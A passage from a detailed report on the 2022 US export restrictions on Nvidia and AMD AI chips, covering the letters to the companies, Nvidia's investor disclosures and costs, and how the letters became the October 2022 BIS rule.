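| H100 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| H800 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

In this example, the A800 takes about 3% longer than the A100, so a buyer could make up the difference with a few more chips. The H800 takes about 15% longer than the H100. It finishes its calculations in less than a third of the time the A800 takes, but its links are no faster, so it spends a larger share of each step waiting for data.

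The delay depends heavily on the job. For a model whose layers are a third as wide, the same calculation gives a delay of about 8% for the A800 and 37% for the H800, although a buyer would have less reason to divide such a small model among eight chips. Links slower than advertised lengthen the delay, but programmers can shorten it by having the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. Traffic between servers usually goes over a separate, much slower network, which was the same for both versions of each chip.

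The H800 needed no license, yet in this example it does the same work in about 40% of the time the restricted A100 takes. A customer in China could therefore legally buy a chip that was much better for most AI work than the one officials had used as their benchmark, which is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the letters. American customers could buy the H100, so the restriction still left Chinese buyers behind, but it did not hold them at the level of mid-2022.

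Chinese engineers also adapted their methods to the slower links. In 2024 the AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. It avoided splitting individual layers across chips, the method assumed in the calculation above, because the reduced bandwidth made that inefficient. Its programmers also wrote software that let the chips communicate and calculate at the same time. Some of this work would have been useful on H100s too, so not all of it can be attributed to the export controls. But for a company with skilled programmers, much of the burden was extra engineering rather than an inability to train a model.

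### Licenses for the restricted chips

Nvidia had little reason to apply for licenses once it had the A800 and H800. An application would have meant a delay and probably a refusal. Even if it succeeded, Nvidia would have been able to sell a chip that, for many customers, was only modestly better than one it could ship immediately without a license.

In August 2022, Nvidia said that it "may seek a license" for a customer who needed a restricted product, but could not promise that the government would grant one or decide in time. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2023), the quarterly report it filed that May, used almost the same words about the published rules. It added that any licenses might be temporary or come with conditions that Nvidia could not or would not meet. Nvidia had received no licenses by February 2024, but without knowing how many it had applied for, we can't tell from this how officials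 treated individual requests.

In its May 2023 filing, Nvidia warned that the government could change the rules at any time to cover its alternative products, the A800 and H800. Nvidia might then be left with stock it could not sell and be unable to develop replacements. In October 2023 the Commerce Department revised its controls to cover both chips, as Nvidia told its investors.

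## What did Nvidia and AMD tell investors, and what did the restriction cost?

In its Form 8-K of 31 August 2022, Nvidia estimated that about $400 million in sales to China were at risk that quarter. AMD gave no figure. In November, Nvidia reported revenue slightly above the forecast, but it also took a $702 million inventory charge, largely because it expected to sell less to data centers in China.

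### The filing of 31 August

The first paragraph of the 8-K, which Mejia (2022) reproduced in full in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, describes the notice and the products it covered, and dates the notice to 26 August. Two early reports, Mejia's and a Reuters story in The National (2022), wrongly said the government had imposed the requirement on Wednesday 31 August, which was the date of the disclosure.

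Nvidia said it might finish the H100 late, have trouble supporting customers who already owned A100s, and have to move some operations out of China. It might also lose the $400 million in sales at risk that quarter, but only if Chinese customers did not want its alternative products, or if the government refused licenses to significant customers or took too long to grant them. Nvidia did not say how much of the $400 million it expected to lose.

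| Compared with | Amount (millions) | $400 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue forecast for the quarter to 30 October 2022 | $5,900 | 6.8% |
| Data center revenue in the quarter to 31 July | $3,806 | 10.5% |
| All revenue billed to China and Hong Kong in the quarter to 31 July | $1,602 | 25% |

The last row includes gaming chips, so the restricted products made up more than 25% of Nvidia's data center business in China. Nvidia's forecast had a margin of 2%, or $118 million, either way, and the sales at risk were more than three times that. If Nvidia had lost all of those sales and replaced none, its revenue would have been about $5.5 billion, well below the bottom of its forecast range.

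Nvidia's investors had already had a bigger surprise that month. On 8 August, the company announced preliminary revenue of $6.7 billion for the quarter to July, about $1.4 billion less than it had forecast in May. The main reason was a 44% fall in gaming revenue from the previous quarter.

Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that moving operations out of China could be costly and time-consuming, and that research, supply, distribution and revenue could all suffer during the move, but it gave no dollar figure. The risk arose because the notice restricted exports to Nvidia's own staff and partners as well as to customers. Nvidia had many manufacturing partners in China, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, and they needed samples of the H100 to develop products that used it. If Nvidia could not send them samples, it would have to do that work somewhere else.

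### Why Nvidia disclosed a private letter

Form 8-K has a numbered item for each type of event, and companies must report most of them, such as signing a major contract or losing a director, within four business days. No item covers export licensing. Nvidia (2022) filed its report under Item 8.01, "Other Events", which companies may use for anything else they consider important to shareholders. Filing under this item is optional and has no four-day deadline, but Nvidia filed on the third business day after the notice. It used the same item in April 2025 to disclose a license requirement for a later chip, the H20.

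A week earlier, Nvidia (2022) had announced its quarterly results under Item 2.02, the item for financial results. Companies normally "furnish" such results to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, but "file" reports under Item 8.01. Investors who lose money because of a misleading statement have an additional ground for suing if the company filed it.

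Although Item 8.01 is optional, Nvidia could not have kept the letter private for long. Its quarterly report was due by 9 September and had to discuss known trends and uncertainties reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, so Nvidia could hardly have left out a threat to 7% of the next quarter's revenue.

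In May 2022, the SEC found that Nvidia had broken this rule in two quarterly reports for its 2018 fiscal year. The company had failed to disclose that cryptocurrency mining was a significant factor in the growth of its gaming revenue, although it had information pointing to this at the time. Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. Less than four months later, its lawyers had good reason to be careful about disclosing another influence on sales that investors could not see for themselves.

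The forecast of 24 August was a further problem. Nvidia had made it in good faith before the notice, and US courts disagree about whether a company must update a forecast that later events have made outdated. But if Nvidia had said nothing and then missed the forecast, shareholders who bought in the meantime could have sued. Nvidia was also buying back its own shares, having spent about $3.3 billion on them in the quarter to July, and planned to continue. A company that buys its shares while withholding bad news usually overpays rather than cheats the sellers. But Nvidia's executives and employees could not lawfully sell their own shares based on such news.

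Nvidia also had to discuss its alternative products with customers in China, who would have realized that something had changed. The news would probably have leaked even without a filing.

### How the share price reacted

Nvidia's shares fell $9.90, or 6.56%, to about $141 in after-hours trading on 31 August, after the company disclosed the restriction. They had already fallen 2.42% during the day, closing at $150.94, according to finanzen.at (2022).

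Early the next morning Nvidia announced that the government had given it some relief, and its shares recovered part of their loss, trading about 3.6% down before the market opened, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). They then fell again and closed at about $139, nearly 8% below the previous close.

Nvidia had about 2.49 billion shares, so the day's fall took roughly $29 billion off its market value. That is more than 70 times the $400 million in sales at risk, and only part of those sales would have been profit. Some of the fall reflected a wider drop in chip stocks. Sriram, reporting for Reuters, noted that the Philadelphia semiconductor index fell by more than 3%, although Nvidia's own fall contributed to that. Subtracting a full three percentage points from Nvidia's fall still leaves a loss of about $17 billion.

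Investors were evidently thinking beyond one quarter. They may have feared losing Chinese data center sales for years, or expected Washington to restrict more products. Share prices reflect such expectations, which can be wrong, so the $29 billion does not measure what the letter cost the company. By the end of May 2023 the shares had more than doubled from their 1 September price, because demand for AI chips had surged outside China.

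Nvidia split its shares ten for one in June 2024, so split-adjusted price charts show closes of about $15.09 on 31 August 2022 and about $13.94 on 1 September. The adjustment does not affect percentage changes.

### The permissions of 1 September

Nvidia told investors in an 8-K filing on 31 August that it was seeking exemptions for its own development and support work. According to its second filing, the government authorized that work after the first filing, and Bloomberg Law was reporting the authorization by 7:12 the next morning, New York time. The speed suggests that officials had not meant to stop Nvidia's own engineering, or at least did not want to defend doing so once it was public.

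News reports disagreed about how long each permission lasted. Supply Chain Dive reported that Nvidia could transfer technology to China for the H100 until 1 March 2023. Taipei Times (2022) gave 1 September 2023 as the end date for the same work and tied it to Nvidia's Hong Kong facility. The text of the filing, which Tom's Hardware quoted, supports neither version. It sets out the permissions as follows:

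- **Development of the H100:** exports, reexports and in-country transfers, with no end date
- **Support for US customers of the A100:** exports until 1 March 2023
- **Order fulfillment and logistics for the A100 and H100 through Hong Kong:** until 1 September 2023

Nvidia's filing does not mention a 1 March deadline, which would have given the company six months to finish the H100 or move the work elsewhere. But the authorization is not public and may have had conditions that Nvidia did not describe.

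The first permission covered exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States, while a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so sending a sample from there to a partner in China is a reexport. An in-country transfer happens entirely within China, for example when that partner passes the sample to a testing company. Developing the H100 could involve all three, and permission for exports alone would not have covered the other two.

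Nvidia needed the Hong Kong permission because the notice treated Hong Kong as part of China. Without that permission, Nvidia would have needed a license to bring an A100 into its facility there, even if the buyer was in the United States.

The permission to support US customers is harder to interpret because the filing does not specify where those customers had to be. Taipei Times took it to mean American customers in China. Tom's Hardware thought it let Nvidia send A100s and parts to China on behalf of customers in the United States, for example for repairs.

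The two end dates gave Nvidia six months and a year. Tom's Hardware saw this as time to find new manufacturing and repair partners, which would mean that the government had only postponed the move out of China. Nvidia told investors in later annual reports that, following the export controls, it had moved some testing, validation, supply and distribution operations out of China and Hong Kong. It did not publish the cost or say how much of the move resulted from the August notice and how much from later rules.

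The H100 shipped without noticeable delay. Reuters reported on 1 September that Nvidia expected to ship it later that year, and the company shipped the first ones before the end of October. On its 16 November earnings call, transcribed in Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2023 Earnings* (2022), the company said that Dell, Lenovo and other server makers would have systems containing the chip that month.

### Third-quarter results

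Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended on 30 October was $5,931 million, according to its finance chief's commentary. That was 0.5% above the midpoint of the August forecast. This total alone does not show whether the $400 million loss occurred, because it combines several businesses that moved in different directions.

| Business | Quarter to 31 July (millions) | Quarter to 30 October (millions) | Change (millions) |
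|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | $3,806 | $3,833 | +$27 |
| Gaming | $2,042 | $1,574 | −$468 |
| Professional visualization | $496 | $200 | −$296 |
| Automotive | $220 | $251 | +$31 |
| Other | $140 | $73 | −$67 |
| Total | $6,704 | $5,931 | −$773 |

Data center sales, which Nvidia had expected to help make up for the decline in gaming, grew by less than 1%. Kress, the finance chief, said on the call that sales of computing products to data centers were about flat and that the growth came from networking equipment. Nvidia had given no public forecast for data centers alone, so outsiders can't check whether that business met its target. It could have fallen short while gaming did better than Nvidia expected, leaving the total in line with the forecast.

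Kress said the restrictions had reduced revenue, but that sales of alternative products in China had largely offset the loss. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had made sure that neither its business nor its customers were affected. He said Nvidia had warned about the $400 million in August because it was not sure it could get the A800, its adapted version of the A100, through its supply chain and to customers in time.

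Kress's account is more cautious and allows for some loss, but neither executive gave an amount. If the restrictions had put the full $400 million at risk and alternative products had replaced three-quarters of it, Nvidia would have lost $100 million in revenue, or 1.7% of its total for the quarter. At the gross margin of about 65% it had earned a year earlier, its gross profit (revenue minus the cost of the products sold) would have been about $65 million lower.

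Nvidia described the effects of the notice together with those of the 7 October regulation, which came out in the same quarter. This matters less for the A100 and H100, because the notice had already restricted both chips for eight weeks when the regulation's chip controls took effect on 21 October, with only ten days of the quarter left. But Nvidia also mentioned new restrictions on "any product destined for certain systems or entities in China", which were not part of the August notice as Nvidia had described it. The company did not separately report the sales it lost to these restrictions.

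Chinese customers could also have inflated one quarter's results by stocking up on the A800 in case the government restricted it too. An analyst asked Kress whether the next quarter's forecast included any such stockpiling. She said she saw no sign of it, because data center customers usually buy for specific projects.

### The $702 million inventory charge

A company with more inventory than it expects to sell has to reduce the inventory's value in its accounts and record the reduction as a cost immediately. Of Nvidia's $702 million charge, about $354 million was for products and components it already had, and about $348 million was for purchases it had promised to make from suppliers but no longer expected to need.

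The charge was larger than Nvidia's operating income for the quarter, which was $601 million. Gross margin fell to 53.6%, from 65.2% a year earlier. Without the charge, it would have been about 65%.

Nvidia said that the charge related largely to lower data center demand in China, and Kress added that a good portion of it was for A100s, which the restriction covered. But she did not mention export controls when an analyst asked why Nvidia needed such a charge if its Chinese sales had held up. She said that Nvidia had started to see weakness in China the quarter before, and that it takes two or three quarters to build products for future demand. With lockdowns and economic problems continuing, the company had reassessed how much it would need.

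There is good evidence for the weakness she described. Nvidia's sales to large Chinese cloud companies had already fallen in the quarter to July, before the notice. In that quarter it took an even bigger inventory charge, $1.22 billion, mainly for data center and gaming products. Nvidia also reported weak demand in China for gaming chips, which the notice did not cover, and blamed the economy and COVID lockdowns. Its Chinese business would probably have done poorly that autumn even without the restrictions.

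The restrictions could still have made the charge larger. Nvidia could not redirect surplus A100s to Chinese customers without a license, and each A800 it sold there replaced a possible A100 sale. It could offer A100s to customers elsewhere, but they were harder to sell because the H100 was about to replace them. Nvidia did not divide the charge among these causes. Attributing all $702 million to the letter would ignore the reason Kress gave, but the loss of the Chinese market for A100s probably contributed to the charge.

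The charge also shouldn't be added to the $400 million, because the charge is a cost, the $400 million is revenue that Nvidia might have lost, and they may partly concern the same chips. A company can sometimes recover part of an inventory charge by later selling products it has written down. In the quarter to April 2023, Nvidia gained $50 million from such sales and from settling surplus purchase commitments, although it also set aside another $134 million. It did not say whether those sales included any of the A100s from the previous autumn.

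Some costs do not appear separately in the accounts, such as the engineering work on the A800 and the staff time spent on licensing. Nvidia did itemize $16 million for closing its Russian branch office, but it had stopped selling directly to Russia months before the notice.

### What AMD disclosed

An AMD spokesperson told reporters that the company expected no material effect on its business. This was consistent with the disclosure rules, since Item 8.01 is optional and a company has no reason to file a report about an event it considers immaterial. AMD's shares fell by almost 4% in after-hours trading on 31 August, less than Nvidia's but more than its statement seemed to justify. Investors may have worried about what the government would restrict next.

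AMD got about a fifth of its 2022 revenue from customers in China, including Hong Kong, but most of that came from products the notice did not cover, such as processors for personal computers. Its accelerators were still a minor business, and some of the largest orders were for government supercomputers in the United States and Europe.

AMD had expected revenue of about $6.7 billion for the quarter from July to September but reported $5.6 billion, a shortfall nearly three times the amount Nvidia had warned about. AMD blamed the weak market for personal computers, and its data center revenue was 45% higher than a year earlier. The license requirement may have reduced its sales of the MI250, but any loss was too small to show up in those figures.

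## How did the letters become the published rule of October 2022?

In July 2022, a month before it wrote to Nvidia and AMD, BIS notified American makers of chipmaking equipment by private letter that they needed licenses to supply China's more advanced factories. By mid-September officials planned to turn both sets of letters into one regulation, which BIS released on 7 October.

### The letters to the toolmakers

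KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials make many of the machines that factories use to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. The industry labels manufacturing processes in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. Toolmakers already needed a license to sell the Chinese chipmaker SMIC most equipment for making chips of 10 nm or smaller, according to Taipei Times' *US expands China chip ban*. In late July, Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, told analysts that the government had extended the restriction to equipment for anything more advanced than 14 nm. The wider restriction probably also covered factories that did not belong to SMIC.

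TechNode's *US further tightens China's access to chipmaking equipment* (2022) dates the chipmaking equipment letters to the two weeks before 29 July. Jeong reported in *US Department of Commerce Orders China to Halt Exports of Semiconductor Equipment* that the letters went to every equipment company in the United States, but only the three large ones are known to have acknowledged them.

As with the chip letters, outsiders had to work out the scope from what executives said. Lam's managers spoke of factories "operating below 14-nanometer". Maire (2022), in *LRCX*, thought they had misspoken and the letter restricted any tool capable of such work, wherever the customer used it. The difference matters because factories making older chips can use many of the same machines. Reuters later described the letters as covering factories that make the advanced chips, which supports Lam's version.

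Lam and KLA did not expect much damage. China made up 31% of Lam's business, but Lam's strong forecast for the next quarter already accounted for the restriction. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, expected no significant impact, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Lashes China With Stricter Export Bans on Chip-Making Tech*.

BIS probably relied on the same legal power for the toolmakers as for Nvidia. In its annual report for the year to June 2022, KLA mentioned license requirements for Chinese customers where the Commerce Department had found "a risk of diversion to a military end use". KLA did not say which notice it meant, but the phrase is close to the wording of section 744.21.

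### Reports that a rule would follow

On 12 September, 17 days after the notice to Nvidia, the Reuters article *Biden to hit China with broader curbs* (Freifeld and Alper, 2022) reported that the Commerce Department intended to publish regulations the next month based on both sets of letters. Its sources also expected further measures against China. A senior Commerce official would not discuss the plan but said the department generally seeks to "codify" the restrictions in is-informed letters by changing the regulations.

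The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobbying group, had told its members a week earlier to expect one or more such rules before the November elections. It also expected BIS to blacklist more Chinese supercomputing organizations. BIS instead tightened the terms for 28 organizations already on the Entity List.

Officials were also asking allied governments to adopt similar controls, so that foreign companies could not sell China the products that American companies had to withhold. Clete Willems, a former trade official in the Trump administration, told Freifeld and Alper that broad regulations suited this effort better than individual letters because other countries could copy them.

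The rule amended eight parts of the EAR, and BIS released it six weeks after notifying Nvidia. Officials had probably started drafting it before they sent the August letters.

### From notice to regulation

BIS issued an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency considers public comments. Its parts took effect on three different dates.

| Date in 2022 | Days after Nvidia's notice | Event |
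|---|---|---|
| 26 August | 0 | BIS notifies Nvidia, effective immediately |
| 12 September | 17 | Reuters reports the planned rule |
| 7 October | 42 | BIS releases the rule, and most controls on chipmaking take effect |
| 12 October | 47 | Controls on Americans who support advanced Chinese chip factories take effect |
| 13 October | 48 | The Federal Register publishes the rule, and BIS holds a public briefing |
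| 21 October | 56 | Controls on advanced chips, computers and supercomputers take effect |
| 12 December | 108 | The comment period ends |

For those 56 days, Nvidia needed a license for exports that a competitor with an equally powerful chip could make without one. The toolmakers' letters came earlier, 10 to 12 weeks before the rule, but the equipment controls took effect on the day BIS released them.

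### The new control-list entries

The August letters had named Nvidia's products and added a performance test. In October, BIS put a performance test on the Commerce Control List in a new entry, 3A090. The entry covers any company's graphics processors, single-purpose chips and several other types if they reach thresholds for both speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth.

To check a chip against BIS's speed threshold, an exporter multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A designer therefore cannot avoid the entry by building a chip that is fast only with shorter numbers.

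The bandwidth threshold of 600 gigabytes a second applies to the total data moving in both directions over all of a chip's connections except those to its working memory, according to an alert on the rule by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A chip exchanges data with its own memory much faster than with other chips, so including memory traffic would have brought gaming cards under the rule.

A second entry, 4A090, covers computers and components that contain a 3A090 chip, and other provisions cover the related software and technology. Together they match the categories in Nvidia's notice.

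BIS also added less powerful chips to an older entry, 3A991. Sellers needed a license to supply these chips to customers in China only if they knew the customer was military. Nvidia's A800 fell into this group based on its specifications.

### The letters and the rule compared

| | August letters | October rule on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The companies that received them | Anyone exporting, reexporting or transferring the items |
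| Legal ground | Unacceptable risk of a military end use or end user | Regional stability |
| Thresholds | Unpublished; Nvidia described them as roughly equivalent to the A100 | Published in 3A090 |
| Destinations | China, including Hong Kong, and Russia | China, including Hong Kong; existing country controls extend the requirement to Russia and several others |
| Foreign-made chips | The recipient's own, if already subject to the EAR | Any maker's, if produced with specified US technology and bound for China |
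| License review | Set in each letter and unpublished | Presumption of denial in most cases |
| License exceptions | Only certain US government shipments | Also some replacement parts and software updates |
| Goods in transit | Must stop | Could continue if exported before 7 November |
| Chance to comment | None | Yes, but only after the rule was public |

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it expected the new requirements for advanced chips and computers to produce about 1,600 extra license applications a year. The military rules had produced only two or three a year before 2020.

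BIS can cite "regional stability" as the reason for controlling an item on its control list. An exporter then needs a license because of what the chip is and where it is going. BIS does not have to make a finding about military customers, which it had to do for the letters.

The military argument remained, but the claims became stronger. Kendler's briefing listed things armed forces could do with AI. In the rule itself, BIS wrote that China was already using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens. BIS's most specific evidence dated from 2015, when it found that China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors in two supercomputers that the agency believed were used in nuclear explosive activities. That case shows that American chips could reach weapons research, but not how Chinese customers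 were using A100s in 2022.

**Destinations.** The regional stability requirement applied only to China. Sanctions imposed earlier in 2022 already required a license to send Russia or Belarus anything on the Commerce Control List, so they automatically covered the new entries. Anti-terrorism controls also required a license for Iran, Syria and North Korea. BIS treats Macau separately from China and did not include it, although Kendler told exporters to watch for warning signs in shipments there.

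The letters had left Chinese chip designers free to have competing accelerators made in Taiwan. BIS closed this route with a "foreign direct product rule", which applies US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. A foreign-made chip that reached both thresholds now needed a US license to enter China if its maker used specified US software or technology, or a factory with major equipment derived from them. Few high-end chips would fall outside these conditions.

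BIS went further by controlling some exports out of China. A Chinese company that used American design software could need a US license to send its own production files for such a chip to a factory in Taiwan. BIS justified this by citing past cases in which chips designed by Chinese companies had supported China's military modernization.

Most license applications faced a presumption of denial. Kendler said officials would review applications from American and allied companies' facilities in China case by case, and Wilson Sonsini read this as covering advanced chips too. But the rule's explanation limits the exception to chipmaking items. An American company that wanted A100s for a data center in Shanghai would have had good reason to ask BIS whether the exception applied.

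BIS used ECRA's exemption from ordinary rulemaking procedure, so nobody outside the government had a formal chance to object before the rule took effect. Companies could at least read the text and respond to it, and they sent BIS more than 100 questions before the briefing on 13 October. BIS also asked whether it should control a broader or narrower range of chips.

### Computer makers that had no letter

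A questioner at the briefing asked whether, for computer makers, the new controls replaced the letters' license requirements. Kendler replied that the October rule's license requirement "governs today" and that these companies could ship 4A090 computers to China without a license until 21 October.

A letter restricts only the company that receives it. Suppose a Chinese internet company wanted a machine with eight A100s in September 2022. Nvidia would need a license to send its DGX A100, but a server maker that already had eight A100s in its warehouse could install them in its own machine and ship it to the same customer without one. The chips and the possible military risk would be the same, but BIS had sent a letter to Nvidia and not to the server maker.

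Server makers still needed licenses to sell to customers on the Entity List and to those they knew to be military. They also depended on Nvidia for new chips, and Nvidia would have taken a legal risk by supplying a server maker to get around its own letter. The gap was therefore most useful to companies that already had stock. Freifeld and Alper named Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Super Micro as makers of servers containing the A100, but no public figures show how many of these servers went to China during those eight weeks.

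With the published rule, every computer maker knew from 7 October which machines would need a license and had two weeks to ship them without one. The deadline was slightly uncertain because Kendler described 21 October as the last day for unlicensed shipments, but the rule's controls took effect that day, so a cautious company would have finished by the 20th.

### What happened to the letters and permissions

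The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) that the rule "codifies" the letters. Kendler's answer also suggests that BIS regarded the published requirement as the one that now applied, but no public document shows that BIS withdrew the letters to Nvidia and AMD.

For most sales this made no difference, because an A100 bound for China needed a license either way, but it could matter for repairs. Under the October rule, a supplier could use a license exception to send replacement parts for equipment that had reached China legally, unless another restriction applied. Section 744.21 has no such exception. If Nvidia's letter remained in force, the company could have needed a license to replace a faulty A100 while another supplier did not.

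The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), dated 28 October, that existing licenses for newly controlled items stayed valid until they expired, unless BIS suspended, revoked or changed them. This probably kept Nvidia's 1 September permissions for its development and logistics work valid, although BIS referred to "licenses" and Nvidia called its permissions "authorizations".

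The rule gave other companies a similar permission, a temporary general license that they could use without applying. It let firms from the United States and most allied countries keep assembling, testing and distributing the restricted chips in China from 21 October 2022 to 7 April 2023, as long as the chips were for customers outside China. Nvidia's permission to handle orders through Hong Kong ran nearly five months longer, until 1 September 2023.

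BIS also continued to authorize individual companies privately. Intel received a one-year authorization to keep running its memory chip business in Dalian, China, according to S&P Global. Suppliers then had to find out which of their customers had these authorizations and whether they were genuine. BIS told suppliers in its FAQs to get a copy directly from the company that held the authorization, and to work out with that company whether a planned shipment met the terms.

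### Where the rule went beyond the letters

For Nvidia, the chip controls mostly confirmed a restriction already in force. The rule changed much more for the toolmakers. Their letters concerned chips below 14 nm, whereas the rule covered factories making processors at 16 or 14 nm or below, as well as advanced memory chips. It also restricted the services of American citizens and companies, even when US export law did not cover the equipment itself.

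On 12 October, Applied Materials (2022) estimated that the new regulations would cut its sales by $400 million, plus or minus $150 million, in a quarter with less than three weeks left. KLA estimated that it could lose $500 million to $900 million in 2023 revenue, before accounting for machines it could sell to other customers. Wallace had expected no significant impact from the July restrictions, so most of KLA's expected loss probably came from the restrictions BIS added in October.

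BIS could still send private letters after it published the rule. A new section, 744.23, restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories, and its paragraph (b) allowed BIS to tell individual companies that they needed a license where it found an unacceptable risk of those uses. These letters followed the same procedure as those under section 744.21.

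## Why send letters before publishing a rule?

BIS gave no public reason for writing to Nvidia and AMD in August instead of waiting for the October rule. Lawyers and reporters have pointed to speed and to the risk that Chinese buyers would stockpile chips. It also mattered that very few companies made such chips, and that BIS could correct a letter quickly if it caused problems.

### The Commerce Department's first statement

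The department first commented after Nvidia disclosed its letter. Nellis and Lee (2022), in *U.S. officials order Nvidia to halt sales of top AI chips*, reported that the department would not describe its criteria for AI chips, but said it was reviewing its China policies to "keep advanced technologies out of the wrong hands." A spokesperson said the department was taking "a comprehensive approach" to technologies, end uses and end users, but could not yet outline specific changes. According to McPherson, BIS also said it might use a variety of legal, regulatory and enforcement tools. Companies could tell from these comments that more measures were likely, but the comments did not explain why the first measure was a private letter.

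The review began before the letters, and Alan Estevez, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced it to Congress in July. In October, BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) presented the new rule as part of the review and mentioned earlier "company-specific restrictions" on the trade and servicing of AI chips. BIS had now acknowledged the letters in general terms, but six days later Kendler declined to comment on any particular one.

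The review had no end date for BIS to wait for. Estevez said it would finish "when the Chinese change their behavior", according to the transcript in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022).

### Speed

Is-informed letters let the Commerce Department impose controls quickly by avoiding a lengthy rule-writing process, according to Inquirer's *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on U.S. chip, tool exports* (2022), a reprint of Freifeld and Alper's Reuters article. The broader rule that followed did not require public notice and comment, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export rules from that requirement. Mayer Brown's *Recent Actions by Commerce Department Reiterates Increased Enforcement of Export Restrictions* (2022) had predicted on 28 September that it would.

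ECRA does provide for a comment period when BIS controls what the law calls emerging and foundational technologies. In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security chose not to use that procedure for chipmaking equipment, citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. A letter therefore saved BIS the time it takes to draft a rule and get other agencies to approve it, but not a comment period. A rule that changes the control list usually goes through these steps:

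1. BIS's technical staff, licensing officers and lawyers draft the text. They have to define the product precisely enough for any exporter to apply the definition, and estimate how many license applications will follow.
2. The State, Defense and Energy departments review the draft, since ECRA requires the Commerce Department to consult other agencies.
3. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews rules it considers significant. Executive Order 12866 gives it up to 90 days, with extensions. The order exempts most military and foreign affairs rules, but not those on exports of non-defense goods.
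4. The administration notifies the responsible committees in Congress.
5. The Office of the Federal Register puts the text on public display. The rule can take effect that day.

The October rule needed a further approval because it changed the terms for 28 organizations on the Entity List. The committee that manages the list can add an organization by majority vote but must agree unanimously to modify an existing entry. Any one department on the committee could therefore have held up that part of the rule. A letter under section 744.21 needs no committee vote.

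The rule also took longer because it applied to chips that foreign companies made with American technology, so officials discussed it with allies first. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology policy at the National Security Council, said on 30 September that he had spoken to a key ally about such controls at 6:30 that morning, according to the transcript in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). The August letters bound two American companies, so BIS had less need to consult allies before sending them.

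Officials still had to decide whether restricting the chips was a good idea. In an interview in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez described a checklist that his team worked through before any major control:

- What is the control supposed to achieve, and is it likely to succeed?
- Can the government enforce it?
- How will it affect industry?
- Does it need allied support?
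- How might the adversary retaliate?

If officials did this before the August letters, they had already settled much of the policy and mainly needed time to write and approve the rule.

The October rule's docket number, 220930-0204, appears to begin with a date, 30 September 2022. If the Commerce Department approved the text that day, the rule was ready about five weeks after BIS notified Nvidia and a week before its release.

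The letters restricted the chips eight weeks before the published controls took effect. This mattered mainly for the A100, which Nvidia was already selling in volume. Nvidia shipped its first H100s only in late October, so the rule would have stopped most H100 exports to China even without a letter.

### Stockpiling

Buyers who expect a restriction have a reason to order early, and news of a rule can leak while agencies are still working on it. Reuters reported in July 2022 that officials were discussing limits on chipmaking tools, and it reported on the October rule 25 days before BIS released the text. A letter that takes effect on receipt gives the company's customers no such warning. Miller & Chevalier thought BIS was probably concerned about stockpiling when it used letters in April 2025 to restrict later Nvidia and AMD chips.

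Chinese companies did stockpile chipmaking equipment. Gregory Allen wrote for the think tank CSIS in October 2022 that China had expected much broader controls on these machines and had bought them far faster than market demand could explain.

There is little sign of a similar rush for AI chips before the August notice. Nvidia's sales to large Chinese cloud companies had fallen in the previous quarter. Nellis and Lee report that Nvidia had booked $400 million in sales of the affected chips to China for the quarter ending 30 October.

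That figure allows a rough estimate of the sales the letters held back, assuming Nvidia would have delivered the chips at a steady rate and buyers would have placed no extra orders. Sales would have averaged $4.4 million a day if the $400 million covered the whole 91-day quarter, or $6.2 million a day if it covered only the 65 days after the notice.

| Without the letters, sales would have continued until | Days | Sales held back if $400 million covered the whole quarter | Sales held back if it covered only the days after the notice |
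|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October, if BIS had made the chip controls effective on release | 42 | $185 million | $258 million |
| 21 October, when the chip controls took effect | 56 | $246 million | $345 million |

The last column is probably closer to the true figure. Nvidia described the $400 million as sales that might now need a license, so that figure could not include chips delivered before the notice. At roughly $10,000 per A100, $345 million would buy about 35,000 chips. Meta was then expanding its main AI research cluster to 16,000 A100s, so the quantity was large enough to matter.

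With advance warning, Chinese companies might have bought considerably more chips, but manufacturing times would have limited how many they could get. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reportedly Asks TSMC to Rush Lucrative GPU Orders* summarizes a report by the Taiwanese newspaper UDN that TSMC normally needed five to six months to deliver a GPU order and two to three months for a rush order. Most extra chips delivered within eight weeks would therefore have had to come from stock or from orders already in production.

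Nvidia had surplus stock. That quarter it took a charge of about $354 million for products and components it already had. If half of this was for A100s ready for sale, they would have sold for roughly $500 million at Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 65%. On these assumptions, a rush to stockpile could have more than doubled the sales that the letters prevented. The true figure could be much lower, because the surplus included other products and the restriction probably caused some of it.

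The letters had much less effect on the computing power China received, because Nvidia largely made up for the lost sales with alternative products such as the A800.

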